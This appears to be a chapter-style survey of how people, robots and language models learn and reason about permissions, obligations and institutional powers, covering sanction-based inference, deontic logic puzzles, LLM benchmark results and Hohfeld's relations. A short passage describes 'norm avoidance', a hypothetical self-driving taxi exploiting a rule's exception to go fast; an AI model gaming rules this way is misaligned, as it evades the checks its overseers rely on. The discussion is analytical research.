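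In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) take the opposite view to Bender and Koller, arguing that a concept's content consists of its links to other things. The concept of fairness, for example, consists partly of its links to impartiality and reward. A child learns these links from the surrounding society, and a language model learns them from what that society has written. They conclude that models already grasp social constructions such as morality, gender and race "in concept".

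This conclusion follows almost directly from their theory of meaning, so anyone who thinks that meaning also requires intentions or contact with the world will reject the argument at its first step. The argument is more persuasive for institutions than for bears, because much of what links "treasurer" to budgets, audits and dismissal is written down, and some of those documents create the links they describe. But a model could have all these links and still not apply them to a particular case. Suppose a pupil's file contains the sentence "He is to stay at home for three days", signed in one version by a classmate and in another by the head teacher. If the model treats only the second as a suspension, and infers that the boy may not come to school tomorrow, the text has preserved the difference in force that Ceresa and Ceresa say it loses.

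## Learning permissions and obligations from behaviour and sanctions

A learner that sees only people's behaviour and the sanctions that follow has to infer from these what people may or must do. Psychologists have studied how children and adults make such inferences, and computer scientists have built robots and game-playing agents that make them. All these learners start with assumptions about rules, and those assumptions largely determine what they can learn.

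### Weak and strong permission

Suppose the bylaws of a park forbid cycling and allow dogs off the lead before nine in the morning, but don't mention kites. Flying a kite is weakly permitted, because no rule forbids it. Letting a dog run free at eight is strongly permitted, because a rule grants it. For a rulebook R and an act p:

- p is weakly permitted if F(p) doesn't follow from R.
- p is strongly permitted if P(p) follows from R.

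Ana's permission to approve large payments had to be strong, because without it the general prohibition would have covered her too.

Suppose a bylaw allows dogs off the lead in a park where people also fly kites, and nobody is fined for either activity. If a new warden objects, a dog owner can cite the bylaw, whereas a kite flyer can only reply that no bylaw forbids kites. A record of visits and fines won't show this difference unless it covers such disputes.

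Strong permissions are easier to learn from documents than weak ones. Reading one bylaw is enough to establish a strong permission, but establishing a weak one requires a set of bylaws known to be complete.

### A hundred unpunished cyclists

Suppose a learner hasn't read the bylaws and thinks it equally likely that cycling is permitted or forbidden. It watches 100 people cycle through the park and sees no fines. If cycling is permitted, the probability of seeing none is 1. If cycling is forbidden and the wardens fine 2% of offenders at random, the probability is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. By Bayes' theorem,

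P(permitted | no fines) = 1 / (1 + 0.13) ≈ 0.88.

The learner is now 88% confident of something false. How far the evidence misleads it depends on how often the wardens enforce the ban:

| Share of offenders fined | Probability of no fines in 100 rides if cycling is forbidden | Resulting probability that cycling is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.006 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.13 | 88% |
| 0.5% | 0.61 | 62% |
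| None | 1 | 50% |

If the learner knows that the wardens never fine anyone, even a million unpunished rides give it no evidence about whether cycling is permitted. But it may not know how often they fine people. Suppose it starts with even odds that cycling is permitted. It also believes that half of all prohibitions are no longer enforced, like the French ban on women's trousers, and that wardens fine 2% of violations of the rest. However many unpunished rides it then sees, its confidence that cycling is permitted can't rise above two thirds, because an unenforced prohibition would produce the same record.

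A single fine is much more informative than a single unpunished ride. If wardens mistakenly fine one in every thousand people who do something permitted, a fine is 20 times as likely if cycling is forbidden as if it is permitted. One fine among the 100 rides would leave the learner with odds of about 3 to 1 that cycling is forbidden.

The calculation also assumes that people cycle equally often whether or not the park forbids it. Bans usually deter some people, so a learner that knew how many people wanted to cycle could treat frequent cycling as further evidence that it is permitted.

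### Acts nobody performs

If nobody cycles through a park, nobody can be fined for it, so the absence of fines is no evidence of whether cycling is allowed. Cyclists may stay away because a bylaw forbids cycling or because the paths are too steep. Obligations raise the same difficulty, since an obligation to do something is a prohibition on not doing it. If every owner cleans up after their dog, there are no cases to show whether an owner who didn't would be punished.

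Gaus and Nichols (2017), in *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, describe a cricket match that shows how long it can remain unsettled whether an act is permitted. In February 1981 New Zealand needed six runs from the last ball to tie with Australia, so the batsman had to hit the ball over the boundary before it bounced. The Australian captain, Greg Chappell, told his brother Trevor to roll the ball along the ground so that nobody could hit it that far. Officials held that the rules permitted this, but it still caused an uproar that drew in the Australian prime minister.

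Someone who had watched only modern bowlers, who deliver the ball overarm, couldn't have told whether the rules allowed underarm bowling. The uproar over an underarm delivery would then have wrongly suggested that the written rules banned it, although the uproar was good evidence of an unwritten rule against it.

Knowing what people want can help a model infer whether a rule explains their behaviour. If a short cut across the lawn would save everyone two minutes and they all walk round it, a rule is a plausible explanation. No rule is needed to explain why nobody bathes in the fountain in January, because people wouldn't want to in the cold.

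### From what is common to what is right

When people know only how common a behaviour is, they use that to judge statements about what is permitted, obligatory or forbidden. In *"Must" people reason logically with "permission" in daily situations?*, Wong, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed 150 people pictures of eight students, some wearing a red tie. Participants rated how well sentences such as "Students are permitted to wear a red tie" described each picture. Agreement with that sentence rose with the number of ties, although it is logically compatible with every picture, including one in which nobody wears a tie. Agreement also rose for "obligatory", though it was generally lower than for "permitted", and it fell for "forbidden". Because participants were rating descriptions of pictures, their ratings may partly reflect what makes a suitable caption rather than what they believed about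 the school's rules.

Children treat what is common as right. The psychologists Roberts, Gelman and Ho told children and adults about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children aged 4 to 13 thought that individuals should behave like the rest of their group. They thought it was bad, for example, for a Hibble to play with the toys Glerks usually played with. The tendency weakened with age, and adults did not judge this way.

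Adults may not outgrow this confusion. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) argues that they also confuse what is common with what is allowed or required. When adults in 30 European countries rated questionable acts, such as paying cash to avoid tax, they tended to rate the more common ones as more justifiable. This correlation is weak evidence of confusion, because people may do things more often when they consider them justified. But the article also cites evidence that isn't correlational.

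Tworek and Cimpian trace the tendency to see common behaviour as good to the way people explain it. Someone asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day may think of the beauty of roses and forget about custom and marketing. Giving roses then seems a good thing to do. Five studies with 629 children and adults supported this account.

*Descriptive norms influence children's injunctive and moral norm beliefs* reports that by the age of six, children's beliefs about what is right depended on how common a behaviour was, except where the behaviour was a matter of personal preference. Children also did not consistently revise the beliefs they already held when they heard what others did.

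A child who copies the majority will stay out of trouble most of the time. But people tend to rely too much on copying the majority, and a model trained on their judgments of right and wrong could learn the same habit. It would then score well on a test that used those judgments as the correct answers.

### The size principle

Reprimands can show how far a rule extends, as well as whether there is one. Suppose a warden tells off three people, all for feeding birds. The rule might be "don't feed the birds", which covers four acts: feeding ducks, geese, swans or pigeons. Or it might be "don't feed the animals", which also covers feeding squirrels, deer, fish or foxes. Both rules fit the three reprimands.

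The narrow rule predicts the reprimands better, though. If each reprimand is equally likely to concern any act the rule covers, the probability of three particular reprimands is (1/4)^3 = 1/64 under the narrow rule and (1/8)^3 = 1/512 under the wide one. This favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1, so a learner that began with even odds should now be 89% confident of it.

Under the size principle, when one hypothesis covers everything another does and more, every example that fits both favours the smaller one. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, gives the example of a friend who picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting less than six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but the six-sided one is the most likely. The rolls are about 459 times as likely with a six-sided die as with a ten-sided one.

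The principle works only if the rule affects which examples the learner sees. If the warden never left the duck pond, all three reprimands would concern birds under either rule, so they wouldn't change the odds. Similarly, Grace's payment log failed to distinguish the two rules because her limit didn't affect which bills arrived.

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) uses the size principle to explain why people draw finer moral distinctions than utilitarianism does, even though children get little evidence and much of it is ambiguous. A rule about lying, for example, could mean "don't lie" or "minimise the amount of lying in the world". Under the second version, a child who fails to stop her brother from lying also breaks the rule. If adults correct a child only for her own lies, the narrower version is more likely to be the right one. May reports that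 recorded conversations with children are consistent with this explanation, and that people tend to read rules narrowly unless someone tells them that allowing the act is also forbidden.

May also points out that much everyday wrongdoing consists of omissions, such as unpaid debts, missed apologies and forgotten birthdays. A theory of moral learning therefore has to explain how people acquire wide rules as well as narrow ones. The size principle allows for this, because a single reprimand for feeding a squirrel would show that the rule is not only about birds. But the theory then depends on children hearing enough reprimands of the right kind.

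Nichols thinks that parents mostly just tell children the rules, and that reinforcement alone couldn't produce the moral judgments people make. May agrees that telling matters, but suspects that children learn the exceptions partly by seeing what goes unpunished, such as white lies. If so, children learn general rules from explicit instruction and infer some of their limits.

Learners may also come to expect certain kinds of rule. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* describes experiments in which people who had learned three rules about consequences expected a new rule to be about consequences too. Other people, who saw examples of strict liability laws, under which even an accident counts as a violation, became more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. So a preference for one type of rule needn't be innate in people or programmed into machines.

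### Reading silence as permission

Learners also have to decide how to treat acts that no rule they know of covers. A learner who assumes that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted will infer many weak permissions from a short list of prohibitions. Gaus and Nichols call this assumption natural liberty. The opposite assumption, which they call residual prohibition, is that whatever isn't permitted is forbidden.

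Passengers may carry anything in their hand luggage that isn't on a sign listing prohibited items, whereas only people on a laboratory's access list may enter it.

Gaus and Nichols found that people who learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, the principle that whatever is not forbidden is allowed. Those who learned permissions tended to infer residual prohibition, the principle that whatever is not permitted is forbidden. People who learned some of each leaned towards liberty. In one set of materials, about which barns mice could enter, a participant explained that "until expressed it is allowed". The reasoning makes sense if the rules come from a helpful teacher. Someone who wanted to convey that nearly everything is allowed would list the few exceptions, so a list of prohibitions is a clue that the rest is permitted.

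The evidence for natural liberty is firmer than the evidence for residual prohibition. In two experiments, with 114 and 49 participants, the answers of people who had learned prohibitions differed reliably from chance, but the answers of those who had learned permissions did not. In another experiment, with 93 participants, the two groups did differ sharply from each other (t = 10.2).

No teacher selects the examples in a record of conduct, such as the hundred cyclists, so a learner can't draw the same conclusion from the absence of a fine as it would from an omission in a well-written list.

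### A robot that learns what it may throw away

*That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system that lets a Baxter robot learn rules about other people's property. A user can forbid or allow a particular act on a particular object, as in "Don't throw this wallet away", or state a general rule. The robot uses the particular cases to search for general rules that cover the forbidden acts and as few of the allowed ones as possible. It also estimates who owns each object from its position, its colour and who last handled it.

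The simulation used 20 coloured blocks. Three people owned five each, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules from examples: not to throw away anything that had an owner, not to pick up anything that belonged to the second person, and not to collect anything red. The table gives the accuracy of the learned rules, averaged over 100 trials. A robot that assumed everything was allowed would have scored 58.3%.

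| Share of cases the robot was told about | Owners known for certain | Owners uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues read the learned rules and found that they generally resembled the real ones in meaning when at least half the cases were available and the owners were known. With less information, the learned rules tended to differ considerably from the real ones, but still gave the right answer in more than three quarters of cases. This is the same problem as with the payment log, although here people can read the system's rules.

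The robot can also reason backwards from a prohibition to an owner:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden).

Suppose the learner assigns a probability of 0.5 to a red mug having an owner, and someone then forbids it to throw the mug away. If its only relevant rule protects owned objects, P(forbidden) was 0.5 beforehand, and the prohibition raises the probability of an owner to 1. If it also has a rule against throwing away red things, P(forbidden) was already 1, so the probability of an owner stays at 0.5.

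In another test, the robot had to collect every block it was allowed to collect, and users corrected its mistakes. It made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 8.75 for a robot that couldn't learn norms. Its rules ended up 97.5% accurate, but it was right about ownership only 34.4% of the time. The task depended only on which blocks the second person owned, so the robot got information about that person's blocks and no one else's. It could learn what it was allowed to do without learning much about who owned what.

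The designers had already given the robot a relation called "owned by", a notion of forbidding, a list of conditions that a rule could mention, and the assumption that anything not forbidden is allowed. The robot had to learn which conditions went with which prohibitions.

Two of the robot's behaviours would be risky outside the laboratory. It treated silence as permission, storing any action that nobody corrected as allowed. It also had no way to check whether someone who claimed to own an object really did. In a demonstration, it refused to let a second user throw away an object that it represented as belonging to the first, but it threw the object away once the second user claimed to be the sole owner.

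### Agents that learn from public punishment

Baxter's users told it what was forbidden, but the agents in a DeepMind study had to infer this from one another's punishments. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) placed several agents in simulated worlds where each could punish any other within range by zapping it. Every agent received a record of every opportunity to zap, including what the potential punisher had seen and whether it zapped. Each agent used these records to train its own classifier, which predicted whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The designers also gave the agents an incentive to punish whatever the group disapproved of.

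The researchers tried this in two games in which an agent can gain by leaving the work to others. Groups with the classifier developed norms that reduced free-riding and coordinated the agents' efforts, so each agent earned more on average. The norms began by chance, when a few agents happened to punish the same behaviour early on and the others learned to expect that punishment and joined in. A group could therefore settle on a norm that benefited it less than another would have.

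Nobody gave these agents a list of rules, so they learned more of the rules' content for themselves than Baxter did. But their environment was designed to make the rules easier to learn. All the agents knew which events counted as punishment, whereas drivers sound their horns to warn as well as to scold, as Vinitsky and colleagues note. The agents also changed colour according to their recent behaviour, so another agent could recognise an offender without having seen the offence, but nothing about Ben's appearance showed that he had given unauthorised approvals.

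The records also listed every failure to punish as approval. In the park example, where 2% of offending cyclists are fined, 98% of the records would show approval, and a classifier that chose the more probable label would class cycling as approved. If norms are patterns of sanctioning, as Leibo and colleagues later proposed, this label may be close to the truth about the social norm, but it would be wrong about the bylaws.

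Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan took a Bayesian approach in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024). Their agents assume that most others follow a shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires. A newcomer can then infer a group's prohibitions and obligations from how its members comply with or violate them. It can learn from people walking round the lawn, which a learner that attends only to punishment would miss. However, this approach needs a stronger starting assumption, because the newcomer presupposes that shared norms exist and infers only what they are.

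### Stated norms and learned exceptions

Recent work has also moved towards giving agents explicit norms. Alcaraz's 2026 thesis pairs a reinforcement learning agent with a separate component that weighs arguments from stakeholders, such as the user and the manufacturer, about which norms apply in a given situation.

People often have to write those norms by hand, and working out all the exceptions can be even harder. Alcaraz therefore adds an algorithm that learns from data which reasons suspend a norm and which further reasons bring it back into force. This resembles May's suggestion about white lies, where the general rule is supplied and the exceptions are learned.

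When a norm has exceptions, an agent can game it, much as other agents game their rewards. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. Suppose a self-driving taxi must keep to the speed limit unless it is carrying a patient to hospital. If training rewards fast journeys, the taxi might learn to pick up a patient whenever it is running late. It would never break the rule as written, so counting violations would not reveal the problem.

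## How language models reason with "must" and "may"

A language model usually receives a rule as a sentence, such as "The treasurer must sign every cheque." To apply the rule, the model has to work out what follows from it. Some inferences that are valid for ordinary statements fail for statements about duties, and logicians disagree about several others, so it isn't always clear when a model has made a mistake.

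### Inferences that logicians dispute

Logicians agree that a duty to sign a cheque doesn't imply that anyone signs it, and most accept the step from "must" to "may".

In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross pointed out that, in standard deontic logic, a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. If somebody posts the letter in every acceptable world, then somebody posts it or burns it in every acceptable world. But the conclusion sounds as if burning the letter would fulfil the duty. Some logicians change the logic to block this inference. Others say the conclusion is true but misleading, because anyone who burns the letter still breaks the duty to post it.

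"You may have tea or coffee" raises the opposite problem. Most people conclude that they may have tea and that they may have coffee, an inference known as free choice. The standard logic rejects it, because one acceptable world with coffee in it is enough to make the original sentence true. Simply adding free choice to the standard logic would be disastrous:

1. You may have tea.
2. Therefore you may have tea or set fire to the kitchen (by the standard logic).
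3. Therefore you may set fire to the kitchen (by free choice).

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that logicians have to restrict the free choice principle or give it up. In the restricted version, permission to choose between options yields a strong permission for a particular option only if no rule forbids that option. Other theorists keep the logic unchanged and explain free choice as something a cooperative speaker implies without literally saying it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus.

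A different difficulty concerns duties that arise when someone has broken another duty. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm presented it in 1963 with four sentences about a man whose neighbours need help. Here g means that he goes to help them, and t means that he tells them he is coming:

1. He ought to go: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them: ¬g → O(¬t).
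4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

The four sentences seem consistent, but in the standard logic 1 and 2 imply O(t), while 3 and 4 imply O(¬t). He then has two conflicting duties, which the logic rules out. Rewriting 2 as g → O(t) avoids the contradiction, but 2 then follows trivially from 4, although it seemed to be an independent claim. Many logicians prefer a conditional obligation, O(¬t | ¬g), but they disagree about when a conditional duty becomes an actual one. Rulebooks contain many duties that apply only when another duty has been broken, such as the duty to pay a late fee.

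### "Must" compared with "certain"

Ozeki and colleagues gave five language models from 2024 a premise and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Their 640 normative problems covered eleven patterns of inference, including Ross's paradox and free choice. For comparison, they wrote 480 epistemic problems, about what is certain or possible, using eight of the same patterns.

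GPT-4o was right on 84.2% of the normative problems and 93.8% of the epistemic ones with no worked examples in the prompt. The gap may not reflect a weakness with norms, because the normative problems include three disputed patterns that have no epistemic counterpart. The answers marked correct for these patterns follow ordinary intuition: free choice counts as valid, while Ross's inference and the step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance" count as invalid. Standard deontic logic gives the opposite answer on all three. Since these patterns make up 160 of the 640 problems, a model that applied the standard logic perfectly would score 75%.

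Averaging the scores over the eight shared patterns gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Normative, all eleven patterns | Normative, eight shared patterns | Epistemic, same eight patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 87.1% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 78.8% | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Phi-4 | 82.5% | 83.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 70.3% | 73.5% | 76.0% |

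Only Phi-4 does much worse with norms.

Among the undisputed patterns, GPT-4o had the most trouble with the step from "must" to "may". It accepted 34 of 60 such inferences, but all 60 of the logically equivalent inferences from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues call this an inconsistency and trace much of it to the way some problems expressed permission. For example, one problem asked whether people who must look after their health "can choose to" do so. GPT-4o answered that this doesn't follow, because "can choose to" suggests an option.

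That is a sensible way to read English. "You may take the train" normally suggests that you may also not take it. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* includes this inference among its test patterns. Such suggestions tend to disappear under negation, since "You are not permitted to take the train" only forbids taking it. A reader who goes by what sentences suggest would therefore often reject the step from "must" to "may" but accept the negative version, as GPT-4o did. To find out whether the model misunderstands obligation, researchers could drop "can choose to" and ask whether someone breaks a rule by doing what she must do.

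The results for "or" are harder to excuse. The models generally accepted free choice, the step from "You may learn to sing or dance" to "You may learn to dance". But they also tended to accept the step from "You may learn to sing" to "You may learn to sing or dance". Each inference has defenders, but anyone who accepts both as valid in the same sense must also accept that permission to do one thing implies permission to do anything.

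GPT-4o rejected Ross's inference in 40% of problems, and the larger Llama in 10%. When the prompt contained one worked example of each pattern, both rejected it every time. But the example for this pattern was Ross's own, about a letter, with the conclusion marked as not following, so the models may only have learned which answer the researchers wanted. When the prompt had no examples but asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o also rejected the inference every time, and Llama did so in 25% of problems.

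GPT-4o's answers also depended on the content of the problems. It accepted the step from "You are not permitted to do this" to "You must not do this" in all 20 problems that fitted common sense, but in only 9 of 20 that went against it. With made-up verbs such as "flibbertigibbet", it accepted 14 of 20. The made-up verbs show that the model could often reason from the deontic words alone. The drop for unusual content suggests that it also relied on what people are normally required to do, which correlates with status. Institutions have many strange rules, and a model needs to reason about those as reliably as about sensible ones.

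GPT-4o scored 78.3% on two-step arguments about norms and 62.9% on those about certainty. The models had particular difficulty with arguments such as "If you want to drive a car, you must have a licence. You don't want to drive. So you needn't have one." This argument is invalid because some other rule might require a licence, but accepting it is reasonable if the speaker has stated all the relevant rules.

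Beller (2003), in *The Flexible Use of Deontic Mental Models*, found that people treat rules as complete. He asked 33 students to imagine controlling entry to a concert. When a ticket was the only condition, the students treated it as both necessary and sufficient for entry in 92% of their inferences. When musicians could also enter without a ticket, most students said they could not tell whether someone who was allowed in had a ticket.

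Beller's experiment also suggests a control for models. He asked each question in two forms, such as "May X enter?" and "Must X stay out?", and the wording had no significant effect on the students' answers. With only eleven students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a model could easily answer thousands of such pairs. If its verdict on whether someone may enter changed with the wording while the rule and the facts stayed the same, it would be responding to the wording rather than to whether the rule permits entry.

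### Four cards and a rule

In a task introduced by the British psychologist Peter Wason in 1966, four cards each have a number on one side and a letter on the other. The visible sides show 7, 8, D and d. Participants have to check the rule "If a card has an odd number on one side, it has a capital letter on the other", turning over as few cards as possible. The correct choice is 7 and d, because only an odd number paired with a lowercase letter would break the rule. Fewer than 10% of people get this right, and a typical wrong answer is 7 and D.

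People do better with a rule such as "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves". Some psychologists attribute the improvement to mental mechanisms that evolved for social rules, but this is disputed. The tasks also differ in that a 7 with a small letter on the back shows that the rule about cards is false, whereas a nurse who doesn't wear gloves when blood is spilled has broken a rule that remains in force.

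Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave nine models 80 problems with deontic rules and 80 with descriptive ones. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right cards. All nine models, which date from 2024 and 2025, did better on the deontic rules. These are some of the scores without worked examples:

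| Model | Deontic rules | Descriptive rules |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 77.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 17.5% | 12.5% |

However, the rules differed in more than the word "must". The descriptive ones paired arbitrary things, such as prime numbers and lower-case letters, while the deontic ones described guards unlocking doors and lawyers filing documents. Familiar content might explain the whole gap. A fair test would compare "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" with "If blood is spilled, the nurse wears gloves", as a claim about the nurse's habits. Abe and colleagues also mention that models may have been trained on problems like Wason's.

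The models' answers to rules containing "not" show more about how they reason. A visitor who stays outside breaks the rule "If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room", and a visitor who goes in breaks the rule "If the lamp is on, the visitor must not enter the room". The card showing the violation matches the rule's words only in the second case. The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, picked the violating card in 55% of problems of the first type and 95% of the second, so some of its success came from wording. People also tend to pick cards that match a rule's words, which psychologists call matching bias. The larger gpt-oss-120b could tell which combinations of facts would break a stated rule. It chose the right cards every time, wherever the negatives stood, so word matching can't explain its score.

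Abe and colleagues left out permissions, such as "If the lamp is on, the visitor is allowed to enter the room". No card could reveal a violation of that sentence, so the correct choice is to turn over none. Permissions would make a good control because a model that treats every rule-like sentence as a demand would turn some cards over. The problems would need to state that no other rule governs entry. Otherwise a model that reasons like Beller's students might infer that visitors must stay out when the lamp is off, and check for visitors who go in anyway.

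### Adding "must" to ordinary sentences

In the card problems, "must" always marks a real requirement, but Park and colleagues studied cases where it doesn't. They inserted expressions such as "must" or "should" into everyday sentences such as "I play with the boy's cars" and asked models whether each sentence was deontic. Adding these expressions raised the share of positive answers from 2% to 98% for GPT-4o, from 1% to 86% for a Llama model with 70 billion weights and from 0% to 54% for one with 8 billion. Their headline figure of over 90% therefore fits the GPT-4o models better than the others.

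GPT-4o also missed duties when the sentence didn't mention them. Park and colleagues tested it on a second set of sentences, in which the duty comes from the speaker's role, as when a laboratory technician keeps samples sealed until testing. GPT-4o classed 6% of these as deontic when they contained no expression of obligation, and 99% when they did.

People also respond to "must", but less strongly than GPT-4o. When 100 people rated everyday sentences for obligation, with 5 meaning a clear obligation, adding "must" raised their average rating from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

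The comparison is flawed because the people judged whether the context implied an obligation, whereas the models' main task was to judge whether the sentence was "deontic", which sounds like a question about grammar. "I must play with the boy's cars" is arguably a deontic sentence, even if nobody has to play with them. Park and colleagues also tried a stricter question, whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases". GPT-4o and two other models then almost never answered yes for the everyday sentences, with or without "must", but the word still affected the other models' answers.

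The word "must" mattered less when models had to reason about a situation. In 110 scenarios, someone had a commitment but ran into an obstacle, such as a food bank volunteer called away by a family emergency. Adding "must" made little difference to whether the models answered that the person still had to comply.

To correct this, Park and colleagues put four worked examples in the prompt, two with obligations and two without, and asked the models to give reasons. On average, the six models had judged 88% of everyday sentences with "must" or a similar expression to be deontic. This fell to 28% with the new prompt and to 41% with the examples alone. The share for the role-based sentences stayed at 95%, so the models hadn't started saying no to everything. But the examples also showed the models what the researchers count as an obligation. One example classed "Parents should bring flowers to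 a dinner party" as no obligation, though some people would disagree.

This is the strongest evidence in the three studies that models follow wording that correlates with status, rather than status itself, at least under the original question. A better test of status would keep the sentence and change the speaker. "You must leave by six" creates a requirement if it comes from the building's caretaker, but not if it comes from another guest at a party. The test should also include duties stated without a word like "must", such as a club rule that says "Members sign the book on arrival". A model that tracks status would treat the caretaker's sentence and the club's rule as requirements, but not the guest's remark.

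### Newer models

None of the three studies tested a model released in 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. Since gpt-oss-120b made no mistakes on the deontic card problems, that test can't show further improvement. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, from October 2026, compares models that reason at length before answering with models that don't, and includes free choice among its problems. More capable models won't make the disputed inferences easier to score, because the right answer depends on a theory of what "or" and "may" mean. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) instead compares models' inferences from "or" with people's, which at least avoids assuming that one logic gives the right answers.

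None of the three studies tests duties that arise from breaking another duty, as in Chisholm's paradox. The emergencies in Park and colleagues' scenarios come closest, but they test whether the original duty still holds, not what the volunteer must do after breaking it. Researchers could test this by asking a model whether she now has to tell the food bank that she isn't coming.

The research that does cover newer models is about their vocabulary. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) compares text written by people with text written by models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models used words of obligation less often overall. The gap was largest for "should", "have to" and "had to", which people use to press a duty on someone directly. In instructions and answers to questions, though, the models used "need to" at least as often as people did. This is weak evidence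 of whether models recognise duties, because a text can impose requirements without using such words.

### Filling gaps by inference

A model's training text will leave out many rules, however well the model reasons from those it has seen. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in 2024 that truths form a "relatively simple web" that lies don't fit into. If so, a model could use the truths it has to work out missing ones and correct errors. In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz argues that there is less reason to hope for this with norms.

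He illustrates the hope with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of three rows and three columns contains a single x. Suppose someone knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row. It follows that the x isn't in the right-hand column, so nobody has to add that. Geography works much like this. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and if two beliefs about their positions conflict, at least one is false.

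Queloz doubts that values fit together like this. He draws on value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, who hold that there are many values, that they often conflict, and that no common scale settles every conflict. Someone may have good reason to tell a friend the truth out of honesty and good reason to keep quiet out of kindness. Both claims can be true, and whichever she acts on, she may rightly regret not acting on the other. So a model can't treat every conflict as a sign of error, and can't count on deriving a missing truth about values from the ones it has.

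*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that the problem is the design of current AI systems, which it describes as indifferent to systematic structure in any subject. Both claims could be true, because Queloz is asking how much help any learner can get from a subject, and he accepts that the language models of his time probably made only limited use of it.

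His examples are values such as liberty and equality. Codified institutions are different. People usually draft their rules to work together, so in this respect institutions are more like geography than ethics. Given the news that Ana is no longer treasurer, a model that represents her association's rules can infer that she may not approve large payments and that the post is vacant unless someone has replaced her. When two rules conflict, a further rule often determines which one prevails.

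But consistent rules can still be hard to infer from one another. If the page with Grace's spending limit is missing from the cooperative's rulebook, the other pages may be consistent with a limit of either 50,000 or 60,000. This gap exists because the board had to pick a number, not because values conflict. Status facts often leave more traces. If the association loses the minutes of 1 March, a letter to Ana's successor or the bank's new list of signatories may still show that she was dismissed.

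Queloz's argument applies more directly when a code uses terms such as "reasonable" or "fair", since judging what they cover can require weighing one value against another. It also applies when duties conflict and no rule ranks them. Suppose a treasurer must pay every invoice within thirty days and must not pay any without a second signature, and the only other signatory is in hospital on the thirtieth day. Both duties are in the rulebook, and reading more of it won't show that either is a mistake.

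## Offices and the powers that come with them

When the board voted on 1 March to dismiss Ana, it changed what she could validly do from then on. "Must" and "may" don't fully describe this act, because the board used a power as well as a permission. An office consists largely of such powers, together with protection against other people's powers. A model could therefore get every inference about duties right and still misrepresent what a treasurer is.

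### Hohfeld's relations

The American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld analysed these differences in two articles in the Yale Law Journal, published in 1913 and 1917. He complained that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. Each of the four is a relation between two parties, so if one party has it, the other has a matching position:

| One party has | The other has | Example |
|---|---|---|
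| A claim | A duty | The association has a claim that Ana present the accounts each year, and she has a duty to present them |
| A liberty | No claim | Ana may keep the books at home, and the association has no claim that she keep them elsewhere |
| A power | A liability | The board can dismiss Ana, and she is liable to lose her office |
| An immunity | A disability | Ben can't dismiss Ana, so she is immune from dismissal by him |

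A liability in this sense needn't be unwelcome. A member whom the board can appoint as treasurer is liable to become treasurer.

Claims and liberties concern what people do, while powers and immunities concern who can change those claims and liberties. A liberty is the absence of a duty not to act. Deontic logic calls this a permission, but Hohfeld also specifies to whom the duty would be owed. An immunity is likewise the absence of someone else's power.

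Like a weak permission, an immunity is hard to learn from records of behaviour. A learner could infer Ana's immunity from a complete list of who can dismiss a treasurer, but not from the fact that Ben has never tried to dismiss her.

### Ability, permission and power

In 1996 the logicians Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published a formal account of what they called institutionalised power. A person has such a power if an act of theirs counts, under an institution's rules, as bringing about a new institutional fact. In symbols, this is roughly

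E_a(A) ⇒_s E_a(F),

which means that when person a brings about A, this counts in institution s as a's bringing about F. It resembles Searle's "X counts as Y in C", but it names the person who acts. Raised hands can dismiss a treasurer if they belong to board members. Anyone else can raise a hand too, but to no effect.

Power in this sense differs from permission. The logician David Makinson gives the example of a priest whose church forbids him to marry a mixed-faith couple unless they promise to bring up their children in the church. If he marries them without the promise, he may be reprimanded, but they are still married.

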